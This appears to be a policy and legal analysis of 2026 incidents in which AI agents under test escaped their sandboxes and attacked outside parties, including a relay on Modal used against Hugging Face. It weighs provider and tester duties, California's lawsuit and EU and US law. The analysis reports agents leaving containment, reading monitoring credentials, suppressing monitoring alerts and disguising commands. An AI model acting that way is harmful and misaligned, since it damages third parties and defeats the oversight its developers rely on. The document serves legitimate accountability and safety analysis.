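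Under these rules, a tester can study whether an agent escapes from a container into the tester's own virtual machine. But an agent that succeeds may then attack AWS's hypervisor, which would put the tester in breach even if no one planned the attack. The tester needs to set the agent's limits in advance and enforce them with software.

Modal's terms are less clear. They prohibit content with malicious code that would damage data, programs or equipment, and they list viruses and worms among the examples. A literal reading could cover malware that never leaves a sealed sandbox. Modal sells sandboxes for running untrusted code, so it may not want to enforce the clause that way, but a tester would be safer with written permission. That permission should be a signed amendment, because the standard agreement overrides a conflicting order form.

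When AWS judges a suspected violation of its acceptable use policy, it considers the customer's conduct, which may include the customer's processes for preventing prohibited activity (AWS, 2021). Good containment could help a tester keep its account after an agent escapes, although AWS doesn't promise this. AWS can also change its customer agreement by posting a new version, so a tester has to check the terms again before each new series of tests.

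### What providers could owe testers

Some duties that would help testers are already in contracts, and others are normal practice but not enforceable. The table separates them based on the published terms and the cases from 2021 to 2026.

| Possible duty of the provider | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate disclosure of the isolation used | Common practice for the type of technology | The version in use and the date of its last security fix |
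| Safe defaults | Common practice | Clear, restrictive defaults for outgoing traffic |
| Prompt patching | Common practice | A deadline |
| Notice of incidents | Contractual at Modal for personal data; broader notice is only proposed | Escapes that expose other kinds of data |
| Usable logs | Common practice for the customer's own activity | Records of the provider's systems after a platform flaw |
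| Enforceable egress limits | Common practice as an option | Closed outgoing traffic as the starting point, which is only proposed |
| A dedicated option | Common practice at large clouds, for a higher price | Ready-made sandboxes on whole machines |
| An emergency stop | Contractual as the provider's right; only proposed as a duty | A promised response time |

Disclosure should be the easiest thing to improve. Customers of e2b's hosted service know only that it uses microVMs, so they can't tell whether it has the latest fix. Providers can share version numbers in confidence if they worry that publishing them would help attackers. Modal already offers customers security documentation and recent outside audits on request. But testers can learn little from an ordinary security audit about whether a sandbox can withstand a capable agent, so they also need to know which isolation software it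 uses and how quickly it receives fixes.

A strict deadline for patches would be harder to write, because some fixes require restarting machines or break customers' programs, and nobody can patch a zero-day before learning of it. But a provider could promise to tell customers when a serious flaw affects their isolation and again when it is fixed. A tester could then pause its riskiest runs in the meantime.

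Better logs would matter most after a failure in the provider's own systems. Customers affected by CosmosEscape had to accept Microsoft's assurance that nobody had used the flaw. A provider can't hand over raw records that contain other customers' activity, but it could give each customer the entries about that customer's account and state the period it checked.

Providers already have ample power to stop a test, but the terms do not oblige them to use it. A stop that the provider operates is most valuable when the agents have got into the tester's own systems, because it would not depend on the tester's monitoring sensors or harness. On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

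An intruder with stolen credentials could use such a stop to halt a customer's legitimate work. Shutting machines down can also destroy evidence, so the provider should first disconnect them from the network and preserve their contents.

### What testers could owe providers

Providers once wanted advance notice of security tests. In an old blog post, AWS said tests were "often indistinguishable from real attacks", so it had created a procedure to avoid responding to them as attacks. Azure stopped requiring approval in June 2017, according to Microsoft, but Azure in China still asks for approval and at least seven days' notice.

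AWS also has a procedure for unusual simulations. According to the 2022 text of its testing policy, the customer submits the dates, the accounts involved, a description and a contact's phone number, and should expect a reply within two business days. Developers could follow the same procedure for dangerous agent tests. Telling the provider about such a test is currently only a proposal, except where an existing approval rule covers it.

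A developer could send its compute provider one notice for a whole series of test runs, stating when the series begins and ends, which accounts it uses and whether the model's filters are off. A separate notice for every run would be impractical, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests.

Advance notice could also make a provider expect an attack and let a real one continue, as OpenAI's staff did after the alert of 27 June. The notice should therefore list the destinations the agents may contact, so the provider can treat traffic to any other address as an incident.

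The contact needs the authority to end the test. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour, much faster than OpenAI did in July. AWS's rules for simulated floods of traffic offer a model. Approved companies may run these simulations without asking AWS each time, but AWS can tell them to stop at any time. A similar rule for agent tests would require someone to be reachable whenever agents are running, including at night and at weekends.

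Testers must also report flaws they find. Microsoft asks for an immediate report, and AWS's 2022 policy also calls for contacting its security team immediately, although its formal terms set a deadline of 24 hours after testing ends. A tester whose agents run for weeks and share discoveries shouldn't wait for that deadline, because later runs could exploit a flaw in the provider's platform before anyone reports it.

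Some compute providers already use contracts to assign responsibility for harm to other customers. AWS's testing policy makes customers responsible for damage their tests cause to AWS or its other customers, but Modal's agreement has no equivalent clause. Such a clause mainly helps the provider, since the injured customer is not a party to the contract.

A small evaluation vendor might be unable to pay for serious harm even if it accepted the duty. Insurance could help. Google Cloud has a preview programme with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz that lets customers share information about their security settings when they ask for a quote. Before covering an agent test, insurers could require similar evidence, such as a recent check that the network is closed.

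### Providers as intermediaries

Governments could also use compute providers to oversee AI developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for providers. They would protect models and data from theft, keep records of how much computing each customer uses, and verify customers' identities and some facts about their work. They could also restrict access for customers who break the rules.

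The argument is that a regulator could oversee many AI developers through a few compute providers. Advanced AI needs large amounts of computing, which a small number of companies supply, and each usually serves several AI companies. Physical hardware is also easier to detect, count and withhold than ideas or software. Governments already use other businesses this way. Banks check their customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering, and airlines verify passengers.

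Heim and colleagues think much of this is technically possible with information providers already have. A provider could probably tell from billing records and basic data about hardware use whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the work used. In many cases the provider would keep the records itself and give them to a government only when the law required it. The paper's main example was a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the argument does not depend on it.

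Agent tests fit this scheme only partly. Heim and colleagues say that providers without access to a developer's code and data can't currently verify whether it ran a particular evaluation. They also propose selecting customers by how much computing they use, but a dangerous test can be small, as with the relay on Modal, which was a single container. A developer may also run its model with one provider and its sandboxes with another, so neither provider sees the whole test.

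Record keeping looks more useful. Heim and colleagues argue that it would help investigators trace an incident to the people responsible. OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to link it to its own agents. Records of who had contacted the relay might have shortened that delay, if Modal had them and could share them.

The paper also covers companies that supply their own computing, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. But when the provider and the developer are the same company, the provider is no longer an independent intermediary, so a regulator or outside auditor would have to do more of the checking.

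*Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a SiliconANGLE analysis by Dave Vellante and Krista Case, is one of several proposals to follow the July incident. It calls for a "shared accountability" model covering AI models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. The model should settle what each party may do, who has the power to halt an agent, who can supply evidence afterwards and who bears the cost. In the Modal case, OpenAI, Modal and Modal's customer could each have interrupted the relay. Much of the evidence came from logs that Hugging Face recovered, and no published agreement settles who pays Hugging Face.

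Moyo (2026) reports in *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended that organisations block outgoing traffic by default and set up independent emergency shutdowns. Lowenstein Sandler adds that organisations should test whether they can disable an agent. This advice is mainly for organisations that run agents, and it doesn't give providers the kind of formal oversight role that Heim and colleagues propose.

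Gadi Evron, who advises the alliance on AI security, told ITWeb that organisations must build controls into agents and monitor their decisions instead of relying on sandboxes or outside records. A provider sees much less of an agent's reasoning than the developer does. But a developer can misjudge what it sees, as OpenAI did in June, so a provider's check would be more useful if it did not depend on the developer's judgement.

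### Objections to a larger role for providers

Customer privacy is the most direct objection to providers monitoring sandboxes. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to run its services or obey the law, and Modal restricts its staff in a similar way. A provider that read every command in a sandbox could see unreleased methods, test answers and personal data.

Heim and colleagues reply that providers can rely on less sensitive information, and that privacy law protects individuals more than companies. The first reply is stronger for agent tests, because a provider can check where traffic goes and how much data leaves without reading the files. Microsoft already runs automated abuse detection on traffic into and out of Azure. The second reply is weaker for shared sandboxes, where one customer's application may hold data about thousands of people.

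Providers' limited visibility is a harder objection to answer. OpenAI's agents sent results from the relay through ordinary public websites, and a provider could easily mistake that traffic for normal use. Microsoft says that automated detection also occasionally flags legitimate tests. A list of approved destinations would reduce both errors when the tester is the provider's own customer.

But the container that OpenAI's agents took over on Modal belonged to someone else. Even if OpenAI had told its own provider everything about the test, Modal would not have known. To deal with this kind of relay, a provider has to look for abuse by strangers as well as by declared testers.

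Monitoring also costs money. At Modal's scale, software would have to do nearly all the checking, with staff available at any hour to judge the serious alerts. Large clouds already employ such staff. A small provider might have to raise its prices or refuse risky work, and testers would then have fewer providers to choose from.

The same costs could favour large AI developers, which can afford lawyers and private machines. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition, because it would apply only to providers that can support large-scale AI and to customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That threshold protects small companies, but it would also leave many agent tests outside the scheme.

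A rule based on danger would fit agent tests better. It could apply when a model's filters are off and its sandbox can reach the internet, however little the test costs. University groups and small vendors would then have to comply too, but the burden would be low if they only had to send a brief notice and name a contact, with no fee or approval process. A provider would still depend on their honesty, since it can't see from outside whether a model's filters are off.

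Heim and colleagues also warn that customers could move to countries with weaker rules, so they consider international agreement essential. Contracts can work across borders more easily, because a provider can apply the same terms to customers in many countries. But a contract alone gives regulators no new powers.

### Should Modal have overridden its customer?

Modal's customer put a server on the public internet that ran strangers' code, apparently without requiring a login. Under the shared responsibility model, that decision was the customer's to make. The best argument for letting a provider interfere is that the harm fell largely on Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision.

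Google calls a closer partnership, in which the provider helps customers start with secure settings, "shared fate." Modal already does some of this by requiring customers to opt in before visitors can connect without a login. A safe default prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants a public server for a reasonable purpose.

Banning such servers would go too far, because some applications check passwords in their own code and may be secure even when the platform's login is off. The provider may be unable to tell whether they are. The Modal case shows this difficulty, since OpenAI mentions a weak key for an application that Modal describes as open.

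Modal's contract also leaves unclear whether a customer may run a server that executes strangers' code in a Modal sandbox. The contract forbids customers to let any third party have "direct access to or use of" the service, and such a server might break this rule. But Modal's own product lets customers open sandboxes to the public, so a customer could reasonably think the server was allowed. Modal could remove the doubt by stating which public uses it permits and on what conditions.

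A better rule would have the provider block a sandbox's outgoing connections when a customer opens it to the public, until the customer lists the destinations it needs. Modal already recommends restricting outgoing traffic for public applications, and this rule would make that the default. The provider would need to see only the network settings to enforce it, not the customer's code.

A server that compiles code and checks benchmark answers may not need outgoing connections. If those connections had been closed, agents could still have taken over the container, but they could not have used it to attack Hugging Face. A provider could close them by default and let customers open them by making a second, explicit choice. It could then ask those customers for a contact and watch their traffic more closely.

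This default would break some applications that fetch data from many websites, and an approved destination can still be misused. The default might not have protected Hugging Face either. The agents already had internet access through OpenAI's mirror and used accounts on three other services, so they might have found another relay.

Once a container is attacking an outside company, the provider has a much stronger reason to override its customer. Waiting for the customer to reply could give the attacker hours more. AWS's terms clearly allow immediate suspension for a security risk to a third party. Modal's terms allow emergency suspension to enforce the customer's obligations, which include obeying the law, so they probably cover such an attack too. If Modal had noticed the relay in July, it could probably have shut the relay down without waiting for its customer.

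## Who is legally answerable when a test harms others?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who must pay when an AI agent under test attacks an outsider. The developer faces the most legal risk, because it runs the agent and decides which safeguards to switch off. California has sued OpenAI, and the European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. No authority appears to have acted against an evaluation vendor, a compute provider or the Modal customer whose application became a relay.

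### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

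The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also relies on public nuisance law, which lets officials act against something that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

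OpenAI has already published some of the facts behind the suit, including that it ran the tests without its usual filters and missed early warnings. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, that its agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The number of organisations OpenAI has notified is a separate count, because one incident can affect several.

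The state alleges that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That fits poorly with OpenAI's technical report, which says the company discovered the mirror takeover on 5 July, before the attack began. If the report is right, OpenAI's monitoring was somewhat better than the state suggests, but its decision to resume testing on 7 July looks worse.

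The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

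California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the defendants to repay improperly obtained money, surrender related profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 each per violation. The total penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, two defendants would owe $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If it counted every misleading statement to a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing could matter more than the penalties.

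OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards. This reply doesn't address the specific allegations, and other companies' failures would be a weak defence if OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal defence may not be due until mid-December or later.

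The nuisance claim is probably the harder one to win. The attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so the state has to show that a danger remains and that it threatens the public, not just particular companies. As evidence, Bonta cites an OpenAI report from October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. The unfair competition claim depends more on whether what OpenAI told people about its safeguards was true, and the state does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

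Other states may follow. A group of attorneys general believes OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Why computer-crime law fits poorly

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Some punish reckless or even accidental damage, but the access must still be intentional. According to the Senate's report on the law, access had to be the person's conscious objective, so careless access is not enough.

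OpenAI's staff wanted agents to break into targets inside the test. According to KQED, nobody told the models to leave the test or break into another company. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. However, an AI model is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. Prosecutors can hold a company responsible for what its employees intend, but no settled rule lets them treat a model as an employee.

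In the vendor's tests, people did intend an attack, but on a fictional company. The closest evidence of knowledge is in the records of Mythos 5. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the model considered that publishing its malicious package to a real registry would be an actual attack, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A prosecutor could use such a passage against a human hacker, but it is weak evidence of what staff who had not read it intended.

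The criminal case against a developer would be stronger if it kept running agents after learning that they were attacking a particular outsider. A prosecutor could then argue that the developer was using the agents as a tool. The published record does not show that OpenAI did this. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack had ended.

The application on Modal raises a different problem, because it may have accepted code from anyone. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from public web pages probably does not violate the 1986 law. The comparison is imperfect, because taking control of a container goes well beyond reading a page. But the ruling makes the disagreement over whether the server had a weak key legally important, because unauthorised access is easier to prove if the intruder had to get past any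 kind of password.

Victims can sue under the same law if they meet certain conditions, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year. They must still prove a violation, and Congress ruled out such suits over negligently designed software. California's computer-crime law also generally requires someone to act knowingly. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore probably rely on a negligence claim.

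### How negligence treats the first public incidents

A claimant suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and caused harm as a result, but does not have to show intent. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen this kind of harm and taken precautions.

Before July 2026, a developer could argue that it could not have foreseen its agent breaking into another company, because no agent under test was publicly known to have done so. OpenAI would find this difficult to argue, because when it resumed its hacking tests, its staff already knew that agents had reached the internet and taken over the mirror. That is the best published evidence for California's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so a claimant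 would have to argue that Anthropic should have checked its network or records sooner.

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, other testers could no longer treat the risk as unknown. Lowenstein Sandler thinks the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures show that the risk is real, though they do not prove an industry-wide pattern. AISI began its own test, with open internet access, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Special rules apply to claims against government bodies such as AISI, but a private company that did the same would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the result.

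A risk can be foreseeable and still too small to justify an expensive precaution. US judges sometimes express this as a formula, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L:

B < P × L

Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If each affected run caused $1 million of harm, the expected harm would be about $43 per run, or $43,000 for 1,000 runs. Testing whether the machines can open an outside web page would cost far less, so a tester could not use the rarity of incidents as an excuse for skipping the check.

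Even a victim who proves carelessness may not recover its losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses could not recover purely financial losses from a gas leak by suing for negligence. The same rule might cover Hugging Face's spending on investigators and new credentials. A claim for damaged or deleted data could be stronger if a court treats it as property damage. California also reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault, and Hugging Face has acknowledged weaknesses in its systems.

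Evidence is another obstacle. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused an incident often holds the main records, and may not look at them until something else prompts a review. Victims can demand documents once a lawsuit begins, but they first need to know whom to sue. US courts generally don't let claimants use later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so a developer can usually fix a flaw without weakening its defence. Claimants could still use a developer's published account of what its staff knew at the time.

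### The vendor, the provider and the exposed application

| Party | Best argument for holding it responsible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | It ran the agent with reduced safeguards and could have stopped the test | Nobody intended the access, and many losses are purely financial |
| Evaluation vendor | It built the environment and gave a fictional company a real company's name | The developer supplied the model and the prompt |
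| Compute provider | It could have cut off an attack from its platform | It may not have known, and its isolation held |
| Customer with the exposed application | It let strangers run code on a server that could reach the internet | It was also a victim, and may have owed outsiders no duty |

An evaluation vendor probably faces the most legal risk after the developer. A company attacked from Irregular's environment could argue that checking the network and the target's name was part of Irregular's job. Courts can divide responsibility between the developer and the vendor if both were careless. A contract between them may settle which one ultimately pays, but it cannot remove the rights of someone who never signed it.

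US law rarely requires a company to control what a stranger does to someone else, unless the company has a special relationship with one of them. This makes a claim against Modal difficult on the published facts. A provider that received a clear warning and left a relay running would be in a much weaker position, since it would know about the attack and could easily stop it.

The Modal customer's legal position is the least certain. A claimant would have to persuade a court that someone who publishes an insecure application owes a duty of care to every organisation an intruder might attack from it. Now that the agents have used the application as a relay, such harm looks more foreseeable for anyone who publishes a similar server. The customer might have its own claim against OpenAI, whose agents took over its container.

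California's complaint also names 100 unidentified defendants as "DOES 1-100". Plaintiffs in California commonly do this so they can add people or companies later. Their inclusion does not show that the state suspects Modal, its customer or any vendor.

### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to formally investigate both companies as soon as December. The plan is so far known only from press reports, and an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

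The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These companies must assess and reduce such risks, protect their models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

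Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI's persistent research model seems to fit both provisions. The purpose of the exemption also supports this reading, since lawmakers wanted companies to be free to experiment without meeting all the requirements for a finished product.

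The first reply is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but a test that reaches real companies by accident does not clearly match that definition.

A better reply is that Article 55 requires companies to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. If the exemption covered everything before release, the duty to manage risks during development would have little effect. The lawyers' side can answer that guidelines do not bind the courts, and that the duty may apply only to further development of models already on the market.

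The exemption's wording also does not cover tests of released models. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to follow other EU laws, so the exemption does not protect a company from them.

The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents all took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the companies could object to a fine for that conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that their risk management or reporting was still inadequate after that date.

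### Which incidents did the law require anyone to report?

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Does it reach the July attack on Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Companies whose models pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Uncertain |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Cloud providers and other listed businesses, usually of medium size or larger | First warning within 24 hours | Possibly for Hugging Face; less likely for Modal |
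| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | First warning within 24 hours | No, because the duty began in September |

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident. Two require an actual death or injury, one from stolen or altered model files and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported such harm from the 2026 incidents.

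The fourth kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. SB 53 requires evidence that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, even though its agents disguised commands. The October report of agents disabling their monitoring looks closer to this definition, but it would have to meet the same risk requirement.

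Pho (2026) also reports, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Constantin (2026) reports, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, having originally opposed the law. According to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could mention weak containment, but they are not reports of particular incidents.

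Whether the AI Act's reporting duty applies depends partly on the research exemption. The incident must also be serious, which can mean harm to health, serious damage to property, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Stolen credentials alone may not qualify, but access to personal data might. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

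Of these laws, NIS2 most clearly binds a compute provider. It covers cloud companies that offer services in the EU, including many based elsewhere. They must report a significant incident in stages, including a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident can count as significant if it severely disrupts the service or causes considerable damage to others. Under the detailed rules for cloud companies, it can also count if a suspected malicious act compromises data connected with the service.

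Modal could argue that the takeover of one customer's application was not a significant incident in its own service, because Modal's platform stayed intact. That argument is weaker for Hugging Face, because agents reached its internal clusters and credentials. Any duty to report would depend on each company's size, its EU business and how the authorities classify its services.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required the companies that make the software to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. JFrog would generally have to report a new flaw in its package mirror if attackers exploited it today, but this duty was not yet in force when OpenAI's agents used the earlier flaws in July.

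SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not apply to a company merely because it rents out machines. A cloud provider that also develops advanced models, as Google does, has duties as a developer. EU data protection law can also require a provider to tell a customer about a breach of personal data it handles for that customer. None of these laws clearly requires a provider to warn an outside company that a container run by one of the provider's customers is attacking it.
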